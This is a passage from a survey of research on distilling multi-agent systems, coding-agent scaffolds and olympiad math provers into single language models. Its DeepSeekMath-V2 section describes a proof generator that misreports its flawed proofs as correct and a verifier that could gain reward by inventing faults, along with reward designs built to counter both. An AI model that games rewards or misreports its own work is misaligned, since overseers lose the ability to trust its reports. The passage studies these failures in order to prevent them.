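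After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain a question and its answer, 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective, and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile different views. QwQ-32B showed all four behaviors studied more often than its counterpart, by 29.3 to 45.9 points. The behaviors were rare in all the instruction-tuned models, which had 8 to 671 billion weights, and R1 showed them more often on harder problems. Kim and colleagues call this pattern a "society of thought".

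R1's conversational tone may come partly from the rewritten examples in its training. Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment without such examples, using reinforcement learning to teach Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, to play Countdown. Correct answers made up 90 percent of the reward and correct formatting 10 percent.

Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent over 250 steps. Questions with answers and conflicts between perspectives became more common throughout, although neither earned any reward. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as fewer became necessary. Reconciliation hardly increased. By step 120 the model was writing "we", and the judge identified two characters in its reasoning, a methodical problem solver and one who preferred trial and error.

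In another experiment, before reinforcement learning, they trained one copy of the model on dialogues between several characters and another on monologues, using the same problems and only correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model trained on dialogues solved about 38 percent of problems and the one trained on monologues 28 percent. With Llama-3.2-3B the difference was larger, 40 percent against 18 percent after 150 steps. The Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so the format mainly made learning faster.

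### Style or separate perspectives

These results depend heavily on what the judge's labels mean. The judge's instructions give "Wait, that can't be right..." as an example of conflict between perspectives, but a person who notices a slip in their own arithmetic might write the same thing. Reinforcement learning could have trained the models to correct themselves more often, and the judge would then report more conflict even if each model followed only one line of thought.

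Kim and colleagues checked that the judge's labels were reliable. Its counts agreed well with those of GPT-5.2 and reasonably well with those of a human rater. They also gave it transcripts of 1,196 real debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers, and it attributed words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four. Every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how often the judge finds several voices in a text that has only one. A critical review, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, takes the agreement between raters as evidence that the researchers found something real, but considers it less clear what they found.

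An experiment on a model's internal state gives some evidence that the pattern affects accuracy. In an 8-billion-weight student of DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues found a feature, a direction in the model's internal numbers, that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening it raised accuracy on Countdown from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening a random feature associated with conversation raised accuracy about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature that was not.

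Strengthening the feature also led the model to check its results about six more times per problem and to backtrack more often. A single solver who checks more would improve too, so the experiment shows that something connected with conversational surprise is useful, but not that the model contains separate perspectives. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

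Separate perspectives help a group because their errors differ. Kim and colleagues measured diversity by the personalities and expertise that the judge attributed to each voice, but these may not affect which problems a voice gets wrong. A more direct test would check how often one voice favors the right answer when another favors a wrong one. *First Try Matters* came close to this test when it found that reflections rarely change a model's first answer, which makes them similar to voting agents that all make the same errors.

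Evidence from inside a model depends less on style. Yi and colleagues report that their model has separate internal directions for different agents, and that they could strengthen or weaken an agent by changing these directions. Unlike R1, though, their model had learned to imitate distinct agents by training on actual debates.

Conversational phrases can also hurt a student's accuracy. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined students that solved certain problems before distillation but failed them afterward. On reasoning tasks, some reached the correct answer, wrote a phrase such as "Wait, let me verify", and then switched to a wrong answer. When the teacher continued from the same text, it kept the correct answer 89 to 95 percent of the time.

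## Agents trained on records of tool use

Distilling an agent moves its decisions into the student model's weights but leaves its tools outside. An agent that repairs software, for example, has to run commands and read the results before it can decide what to do next. Training can teach a model which command to choose and how to respond when it fails, but a computer still has to run the command. A debate among language models, by contrast, consists entirely of text, so a single model can write out every part of it. A student distilled from an agent may also still depend on the rest of the scaffold.

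### Making trajectories for coding agents

Researchers usually test coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from real open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code and a report, and it succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. Training requires thousands of similar tasks, each with tests that check whether a repair works.

*SWE-smith* (2025) describes 50,000 coding tasks made by altering existing code in 128 projects. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a 32-billion-weight model trained on records of agents attempting these tasks, solved 40.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified.

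In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made tasks from real code changes, starting with 6 million accepted pull requests (proposed changes that a project adopted). Three agents turned each suitable change into a task. An environment builder installed the project in an isolated container, using error messages to find out which other software it needed. A test writer produced tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code, along with tests that must pass on both. A third agent wrote the problem description. It could not reuse the original description as it was, because the programmer had often written it after the fix and it might give away the solution. The agent also had to name any new function the tests called, since a solver could not guess the name.

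The researchers built at most ten containers per project because building one for every change would have taken too many resources. They tried each remaining change in the container closest to it in time and discarded the change if the tests failed. This left 100,000 tasks from 5,200 projects. The median task changes three files and has two tests that must go from failing to passing.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, then worked on 25,000 of the tasks and produced 71,498 trajectories that passed the researchers' quality filter. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model with about 30 billion weights, on these trajectories. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22 to 64 percent (the paper's introduction gives 60). They excluded the benchmark's projects from the training tasks, but the original model may have seen some of that code in pretraining.

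At each turn of a recorded trajectory, the student receives the task, the earlier turns and the tool results so far, and learns to write the teacher's next reasoning and tool call. Trainers often leave the tool results out of the prediction targets, because the student does not need to predict what a tool will return.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), imitation is good at teaching an agent the correct format for tool calls and the basic order of steps, but worse at teaching it to recover from errors, the usual weakness of learning from a teacher's recordings. A filter that checks only the final result also keeps runs that succeeded through careless or unsafe actions, which the student may copy.

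### A fixed pipeline as preparation

Reinforcement learning can give an agent practice with its own mistakes, but a coding agent may take dozens of steps before a test shows whether it succeeded, and the reward does not show which steps helped. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) avoided this problem by first training a model on single steps of a fixed pipeline, in which control code rather than the model decided the order of the steps.

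In this pipeline, the model worked both as a bug fixer, which found and edited the relevant files, and as a test writer, which wrote a test that reproduced the reported bug. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained a base model with 72 billion weights on about 150 billion tokens of problem reports and code changes. A third of the tokens came from changes rearranged to look like the pipeline's steps. The researchers then trained the model on examples of both roles by DeepSeek-R1 and used reinforcement learning on the editing step. A repair earned a reward if it passed every test, and a new test earned one if it failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code.

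In the finished pipeline, the model wrote 40 repairs and 40 tests for each problem, and the control code chose the repair that did best on the tests. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.0 percent, with one repair and one test, to 60.4 percent. Choosing among three repairs with three tests scored higher than a majority vote among 40 repairs. The method resembles the best-of-eight system, except that it scores repairs by running tests the model wrote.

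Yang and colleagues then replaced the pipeline with SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the model decides when to read, edit or test. They trained the model on 5,016 trajectories that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced on *SWE-smith* tasks. The trained model solved 48.6 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 40.2 percent for SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was trained on the same data but has less than half as many weights.

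For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained four versions of their own model, one from each stage of training, on the same trajectories. The version that had completed the pipeline training needed only about 100 trajectories to match the base model trained on all 5,016. Most of this advantage came from the first stage, training on 150 billion tokens of code and problem reports. With 200 or more trajectories, the version that had gone through only this stage did about as well as the later ones.

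They also counted the agents' successes after the first repair, before any tests were rerun. The agent built on the base model had succeeded in 484 of 1,500 attempts, and the one built on the fully trained model in 605. Continuing to the end added 94 successes for the first agent and 113 for the second. So 121 of the second agent's 140 extra successes came from better first repairs, and only 19 from better testing and revising.

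The student kept the pipeline's ability to find and fix bugs but not its selection among 40 candidates, which is a substantial loss. When the free-running agent tried each problem ten times, at least one attempt succeeded on 74.0 percent of the problems, but without a reliable test nobody would know which attempt to use.

Before training on any trajectories, the version with reinforcement learning did worse as a free-running agent than the version just before it. Yang and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning version had become too used to the pipeline's input and output format.

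### One model in every role

Systems that search the web and write up their findings often divide the work among several models. A planner breaks the question into parts, a coordinator assigns them, and other models search, read or run code. Li, Chen and colleagues explain that training all of these models together is not yet practical, so most researchers train only the planner and connect it directly to a few tools.

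Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Agents*, trained one model to play all the roles in a multi-agent system, using the open-source system OAgents as the teacher. For each step, they recorded which agent acted, what it was trying to do and what it got back, then joined these records into one long text with tags marking the roles. The student writes a plan, a search request, a reflection on the results and a check of the answer, all in the same text. Control code only has to run the tools and insert their results.

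The filter removed runs with wrong answers, redundant tool calls or fewer than five interactions. It favored runs in which a checking agent questioned the answer and the system then corrected it, much as AgentArk did with debates. This left 16,433 trajectories for web research. The team then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if a judge model accepted the final answer and 0 otherwise. For the main web-research training, the team dropped questions that a larger model could often answer from memory, so that the student had to search.

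The table shows the percentage of questions that a student with 32 billion weights answered correctly. GAIA contains practical questions that take several steps to answer, BrowseComp contains questions about facts chosen to be hard to find on the web, and HLE contains expert-level academic questions.

| System | GAIA | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model without tools | 6.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
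| Student after imitation | 50.5 | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| Student after reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| OAgents running on GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 13.7 | 20.2 |

On GAIA, the student came within three questions of the full system on a test of only 103. But the first row makes the training look more effective than it was, because the original model had no tools. The same model scored 28.2 percent on GAIA with Search-o1, which adds web search through prompting, so tools account for almost half of the improvement.

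It is also unclear how much the multi-agent records helped. WebSailor, based on the same model but following a simpler loop of thinking, acting and reading, scored 53.2 percent, only two questions fewer. The gap was somewhat larger after imitation alone, at 50.5 against 46.6 percent.

On a sample of ten GAIA questions, the student used 84.6 percent fewer tokens than a conventional multi-agent system, partly because its roles share one context and don't have to send each other messages. But it can't be upgraded by swapping in a better model, as a compound system such as OAgents can. OAgents is listed at 66.7 percent on GAIA with Claude 3.7 in place of GPT-4.1.

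The team also gave students tools that they had not trained with, and described the tools in the prompt. Deciding when to use a tool transferred to new tools more easily than the exact way of calling one. A student trained on code and mathematics used web search correctly on its first try. When a question required the density of honey, it looked up the value and then did the calculation in Python. A student trained on web research called the Python tool at the right moments, but in the vast majority of cases it got the format wrong, for instance by leaving out the marks around a block of code, and the run failed. *Chain-of-Agents* attributes the difference to the code student having learned to be exact about format, but gives no success rates for this test.

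### Models that direct copies of themselves

When one text contains every role, the roles have to take turns, and everything they read fills the same context. In an agent swarm, as *SwarmBench* (2026) defines it, an orchestrator model creates other agents while it works, gives each one a role, tools and its own context, and combines their reports. The agents can work at the same time.

Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to be such an orchestrator. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the model can choose to create a sub-agent, just as it can choose to call a tool, and reinforcement learning shapes when it creates one. Moonshot reports that K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and that its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 over 4,000 steps.

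A recursive language model works in a similar way on very long documents. The control code stores the document outside the model's context, and the model writes programs that search it, cut it into pieces and call a copy of the model on each piece. Each copy then reads only a small part of the document.

In both designs, training can teach the model when to split a task, how to describe each part and how to combine the answers. The scaffold still has to start the copies, keep their contexts separate, enforce limits and return the results. If a trained orchestrator calls a sub-agent in a scaffold without that feature, none will start. This kind of student recreates the compound system each time it runs, and the user still pays for every call.

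It is hard to judge how much the training contributes. K2.5 was the only industrial model in the survey whose developer had publicly reported training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, and Moonshot has not released enough detail to reproduce the result. The numbers of sub-agents and steps measure how large a swarm can get, not whether a trained orchestrator divides work better than an untrained one with good instructions.

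### The same model in another scaffold

A student that still needs a scaffold may need the particular one in its training data. To test this, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, built software that sits between a coding scaffold and its model, so that any model can run in any scaffold. They tested four models trained on coding trajectories, as well as the original models they were trained from.

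Most public trajectories come from OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Claude Code and OpenCode both include a planning phase, while mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and only lets the model run terminal commands. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
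| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The scores of the trained models vary more across scaffolds than those of the original models, and Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training made the models dependent on particular scaffolds. Outside OpenHands, the trained models lost part of their gains but still beat their original models in 11 of 12 cases, usually by a wide margin. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, by contrast, some students scored lower than they had before training.

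SWE-Lego is the one exception in the table because it writes its tool calls in a form that OpenCode can't read, so most of its runs contained no valid action. Two other models at first failed completely in Claude Code because of a mismatch in maximum text length, which the researchers fixed before measuring the scores. An engineer can fix such faults without retraining the model, so they are weak evidence of what it has learned.

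Thangarajah and colleagues think the rest of the gap comes mostly from planning habits, such as how an agent divides up the work and when it stops reading and starts editing. To test how much planning matters, they ran another Qwen model in Claude Code and changed only its plan. It solved 42.8 percent of the problems with no plan, 48.2 percent with its own plan and 57.8 percent with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this gain may come from extra reading, because the planning phase could last up to 500 turns.

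The researchers then tried to train the Qwen model to plan for itself. GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, worked in Claude Code on tasks from a set of about 5,000, first writing a plan and then following it. The researchers kept only the 576 runs that fixed the problem. After training on these, the Qwen model reached 52.8 percent without a plan and 55.8 percent with its own plan, close to what it had achieved with Claude's plans. Training on the planning phase alone gave 53.8 percent without a plan. The model had therefore learned to work in a more organized way even when it didn't write a plan first.

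Much less of this gain transferred to other scaffolds. Without a plan, training added 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The last is 8 problems out of 500 and could be chance. Thangarajah and colleagues report larger gains of 7.0 and 3.4 points in the other two scaffolds, but they compare the trained model using a plan with the original model using none. They interpret the results as evidence of a general planning skill, but the numbers better fit a small general improvement plus a larger one specific to Claude Code.

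More varied training data might help agents work in different scaffolds, but the evidence is mixed. Nex-N1 learned from trajectories in several formats and did well in Claude Code, but its score fell by about half in OpenCode and by more than two thirds in mini-SWE-agent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one model's abilities carried over well across several scaffolds with different prompts and tools. DeepSeek credits the variety of environments and tool formats in its synthetic training data. Its results may have been better because its training mixture was broader or its model stronger, but DeepSeek was also testing its own model.

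### How much the scaffold still adds

The choice of scaffold also matters for models trained on a wide range of tasks. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared scaffolds on realistic office-style work with ten models, and no scaffold was best for all of them. For one model, GLM-5.3, the share of general tasks completed in full varied by 13.5 percentage points across scaffolds. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites an earlier test, Claw-SWE-Bench, in which changing the scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4, with the prompt, budget and grading kept the same.

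*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that replacing the scaffold can also reverse the order of two models on the same benchmark. The company that makes a model does not always make the best scaffold for it. On LOCA-Bench, a MiniMax model running in OpenAI's Codex outperformed both of the study's reference pairings of a model with its native scaffold.

Some results suggest that strong models need less help from a scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared OpenCode with a simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified. OpenCode's advantage gradually shrank across successive Qwen models. The pattern was less regular among DeepSeek models, and the paper suggests that a weak model cannot use a complicated scaffold well, while a strong one solves many of the problems without it. A shrinking advantage would be expected if the scaffold's work were moving into the weights.

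But the gap between scaffolds can also shrink because the test has become too easy to show a difference. It remained large on a harder task, analyzing data on where genes are active in tissue. *SpatialBench* (2025) ran Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, in three scaffolds. The model scored 38.4 percent in a small scaffold based on mini-SWE-agent, 48.1 percent in Claude Code and 61.7 percent in Latch. The richer scaffolds helped mainly on problems that took many steps and some programming.

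Removing the scaffold altogether shows more clearly what a student has absorbed. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested two SWE-agent-LM models, both trained on agent trajectories, with and without the scaffold. Each model had to write a missing method in Django, a large Python project. In one version, the model worked as an agent inside SWE-agent and had to find the relevant code itself. In the other, it was given the code and only had to write the method.

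| Model | In SWE-agent, 10 steps | In SWE-agent, 75 steps | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.51 | not reported | 5.85 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.62 | 63.51 | 66.57 |

The larger student did better without the scaffold, and as an agent it needed 75 steps to come close to the same score. The smaller student lost about three quarters of its score when the scaffold was removed. The untrained models, like the larger student, did better without the scaffold, so the smaller student's dependence on it probably came from training.

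Even the larger student was no better at writing the method directly than the model it started from, although it was better inside the scaffold. It had learned to work as an agent without becoming a better programmer in general. This result covers one project and one kind of task. In *Kimi-Dev*, by contrast, practice on single steps helped a model that later worked as an agent. Skill at single steps seems to transfer to the longer process more readily than the reverse.

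### Pipelines rewritten as instructions

A builder can also replace a pipeline with a single agent without changing the model's weights, by writing the pipeline down as instructions. These usually take the form of a skill, which includes a short description that the model reads to decide when to use it.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) converted three small systems in this way, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In the system for grade-school math, three agents had broken down the problem, solved it and checked the solution, and the new version did all three steps in a single call. Accuracy fell from 94 to 92 percent on the math problems and rose from 84 to 88 percent on questions that require combining several facts. Both versions scored 100 percent on the programming test, but it checked only whether the code had valid syntax, so it could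 not detect a loss of quality. The single call used 54 percent fewer tokens on average and took half the time.

Li also specifies which systems can be converted without changing their behavior. The agents must be able to act one after another, share everything they know and run on the same model. This rules out systems that rely on separate samples, private information or opposing sides in a debate. For example, a model that writes eight answers in one text can read the first seven before it writes the eighth, so the answers are not independent. Training a student model is less restricted, because the eight separate samples are needed only to make the training data. The student can then learn to give best-of-eight answers in a single sample.

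Models can also struggle to choose among many instructions. Li gave models libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that they chose the right skill reliably up to a certain library size, after which accuracy dropped sharply. Similar skill descriptions hurt accuracy more than library size alone. Having the model choose a group of skills first, then a skill within it, restored much of the lost accuracy.

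Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, distinguished two things that a pipeline can pass on. Its resources, such as tools and written knowledge, let an agent do more. Its guidance, the rules about which step comes next and which method to choose, narrows what the agent will try. The researchers tested the effect of guidance alone by comparing two skills with the same resources.

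In one experiment, an agent had to estimate from data how much one thing affects another, such as the effect of a training program on wages. The guidance raised the agent's score by 19.6 points when the researchers graded its choice of statistical method, but lowered it by 10.3 points on the same tasks when they graded how close its estimate was to the true value. Both figures are on a scale that adjusts for the agent's performance without the guidance.

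This happens because the two scores measure different things. The first measures only whether the agent picks the expected method, which is more likely if it follows the pipeline. The numerical error also depends on details such as which variables to include, and several methods can come close to the truth. Guidance that holds the agent to one approach can rule out others that would have given a smaller error.

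Xu and colleagues propose measuring this before writing the skill. They run the agent many times on the same question and measure how much each pair of runs differs in behavior and in score. Their measure, F, is 1 minus the rank correlation between these two differences. If runs that behave differently also score differently, F is close to 0, and steering the agent toward the behavior of successful runs should help. If there is no relationship, F is about 1, and steering should help little. With 20 runs on each of 20 questions, F was 0.53 for the choice of method and 0.85 for the numerical error.

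Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of including the guidance fell as F rose, with a correlation of −0.80. The resulting method, AdaSkill, therefore always keeps the tools and knowledge and drops the code that coordinated the agents, but includes the guidance only when F is low. It performed well on 11 data-analysis datasets at a much lower cost than the original systems.

The same guidance could harm a distilled student, because trajectories record the pipeline's choices along with its skills. A student trained on this pipeline would probably learn to prefer the expected method on every task, even when only the number matters. A builder can delete the harmful rule from a written skill, but a student would need more training to unlearn the preference, as with the scorer's mistakes in the best-of-eight case.

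## Olympiad mathematics: from a formal pipeline to single models

A single model can outperform a compound system without being distilled from it. This seems to have happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, three in each of two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered a system built around a program that checks proofs. A year later, models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language scored higher.

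### Search inside a proof checker

AlphaProof, the main part of the 2024 system, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from what came before.

AlphaProof used AlphaZero, a successor to the AlphaGo Zero training loop, and treated a proof like a board game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is one step in Lean, and the program wins when nothing is left to prove. A language model proposes steps, and a search explores where they lead.

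This kind of training needs many problems, and people have written relatively few in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the company trained Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even a faulty translation could serve as an exercise. As in Go, the system searched for solutions and trained its model on those it found, in this case proofs that passed Lean's check. AlphaProof worked through millions of statements in the weeks before the contest.

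For the contest itself, people translated the six problems by hand. A faulty translation would have led to a proof of the wrong statement. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It made up variations of each problem and learned from proving them until it could solve the original.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry by joining a language model to a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from known ones by fixed rules. The language model mainly suggested extra points to add to the diagram. The system solved the 2024 problem in 19 seconds by adding a point that formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle, which created several pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the system could solve 84 percent of the contest's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared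 with 54 percent for its predecessor.

Together the two programs solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. The programs took minutes on one problem and up to three days on others. They failed on both combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arranging things.

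### Proofs in ordinary language

| Year | Entry | Score | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Specialist programs with formal checking |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | General model with extra training and parallel thinking |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | General model with several agents in parallel |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Language model |
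| 2026 | Huawei's Xiaoyi agent | 42 | Agent system built for the contest |

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five problems perfectly, and that the contest's coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs. Google DeepMind had trained this version with new reinforcement learning methods on data that included theorem proving. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions.

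OpenAI's model solved the same number of problems under the same time limit, without tools or internet access. OpenAI hired three former medalists, who graded each proof and agreed on every grade. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher than the model.

OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which was again in combinatorics. Alexander Wei, who led the project, considered this a sign of progress, since earlier models tended to produce a convincing but wrong proof.

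Both 2025 entries still contained something like a scaffold. Luong and Lockhart explain that parallel thinking lets Gemini explore several solutions at once and combine them before it answers. Noam Brown, another member of OpenAI's team, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the team had also scaled up parallel computation and that this had "a multi-agent component", but gave no details. Neither company has published how much the parallel work added, so we can't tell from the 2025 scores what a single chain of thought would have achieved.

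In July 2026 two AI entries earned full marks at the IMO. One was dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the lightest of three related models. The other was a Huawei agent system designed for the contest. The IMO's president confirmed its score in a statement quoted in *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (中华网, 2026). According to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), the system turned each problem into a formal representation, went back to check intermediate results, and called tools for algebra and for drawing diagrams.

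### Replacement without known distillation

Nobody has shown that the 2025 models learned from AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry. Google says it used theorem-proving data but has not said where the data came from. The data could include AlphaProof's proofs translated into ordinary language. OpenAI's team avoided Lean because it wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics, so it is unlikely to have trained on a competitor's Lean proofs.

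The two approaches seem to have developed side by side at Google. The company had already tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and reported promising results. Thang Luong led that work and then directed the 2025 entry. Google continued to develop AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry after Gemini had outscored them.

The formal approach continued to make progress. Seed-Prover, a later system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems from 2025.

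This history is relevant to forecasting because it shows that a task that needed a specialist system one year may need only a general model the next. It includes no student trained on AlphaProof's output, so it can't show which of AlphaProof's behaviors would survive distillation.

### A proof checker trained into the prover

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a real transfer. Its developers trained one model to find faults in proofs, then used it to train another model to write proofs and find faults in its own work. They were responding to a weakness in the training of DeepSeek-R1, which rewarded only the final answer. A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check.

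They first collected 17,503 mathematics contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

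Under this reward, when a proof deserves 0, the verifier earns full marks for predicting 0 even if the faults it lists do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's lists of faults and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The meta-verifier's average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Because the meta-verifier's grades were also used in training, some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly, rather than from listing faults more accurately.

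Next they trained the generator, the model that writes proofs. When they had simply asked it to check its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. This is the same weakness that *First Try Matters* found in other reasoning models. So they had the generator write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assigned score) · (meta-verification grade of the assessment)

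The reward is zero if the response does not follow the required format. The table shows some worked cases, assuming that every honest assessment gets a perfect grade.

| The proof | The generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | Claims it is complete | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Correctly identifies the flaw | 0.24 |
| Small gaps | Claims it is complete | at most 0.50 |
| Small gaps | Correctly identifies the gaps | 0.62 |
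| Complete | Says so | 1.00 |

The generator always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a far higher one for repairing it. It therefore has an incentive to look for flaws while it can still fix them.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. At first, experts labeled the new proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. Later, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and accepted an analysis that reported a fault only if most meta-verifications confirmed it. A proof got a low score if enough of these analyses were confirmed and a perfect score if none were. Unclear cases were dropped or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automated labeling replaced human labeling completely.

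The two roles also ended up in a single model that could both write proofs and grade them. Each round trained the verifier first, and the generator started as a copy of it. The next round's verifier then started from a model that combined both skills.

The verifier's ability to find faults was kept, but it changed from a separate part into written checks by the generator. As with the best-of-eight scorer, an engineer can no longer swap out the checker, and the checker is likely to miss the same mistakes as the prover.

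### How much search remained

On 91 problems at about the level of China's national high-school mathematics league, single attempts by DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas tested. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and it may have favored the kind of proof it had helped train the model to write.

Human experts graded the harder tests, in which the model had much more help from control code. For each problem, the code collected 64 proofs and had the model analyze each one 64 times. It kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight analyses of it, preferring those that reported faults. The model then wrote an improved proof for every pair. The process repeated until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

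| Contest | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The IMO result corresponds to 35 points, the same score as Gemini and OpenAI's model. On the Putnam, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

Each round produces 512 new proofs. If each gets 64 analyses, 16 rounds take over half a million analyses for one problem. The student had learned to check its own work, and its developers then built a much larger scaffold around that skill. They say they added part of it because, on difficult problems, the model often identified its proof as invalid but had no room left within its 128,000-token limit to repair it. Letting it read its previous attempt and try again, up to seven times, improved the proofs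 substantially.

Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a proof is correct if the checks' errors are independent. If the verifier detects a certain flaw only 5 percent of the time, the chance that it misses the flaw in all 64 checks is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent. But if the model cannot identify why a step is wrong, it will miss the flaw every time, just as KataGo's search kept returning the same wrong value for positions its network evaluated incorrectly. Across the three contests, all 20 problems that the experts counted as fully solved had passed every check, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults itself. These results are encouraging, but they cover only 24 problems from familiar kinds of contest.

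### Machine checking comes back

AlphaProof could not submit a false proof of its formal statement, because Lean would have rejected it. The models that replaced it in 2025 lost this guarantee, so human graders had to check their proofs. Human grading works for six Olympiad problems with known solutions, but research mathematics is harder to grade. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, which covers ten research-level problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish for them without expert review.

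In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It also published Lean versions, which restored the formal guarantee of correctness from outside the model. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each problem but did not report how many others it had tried without success.

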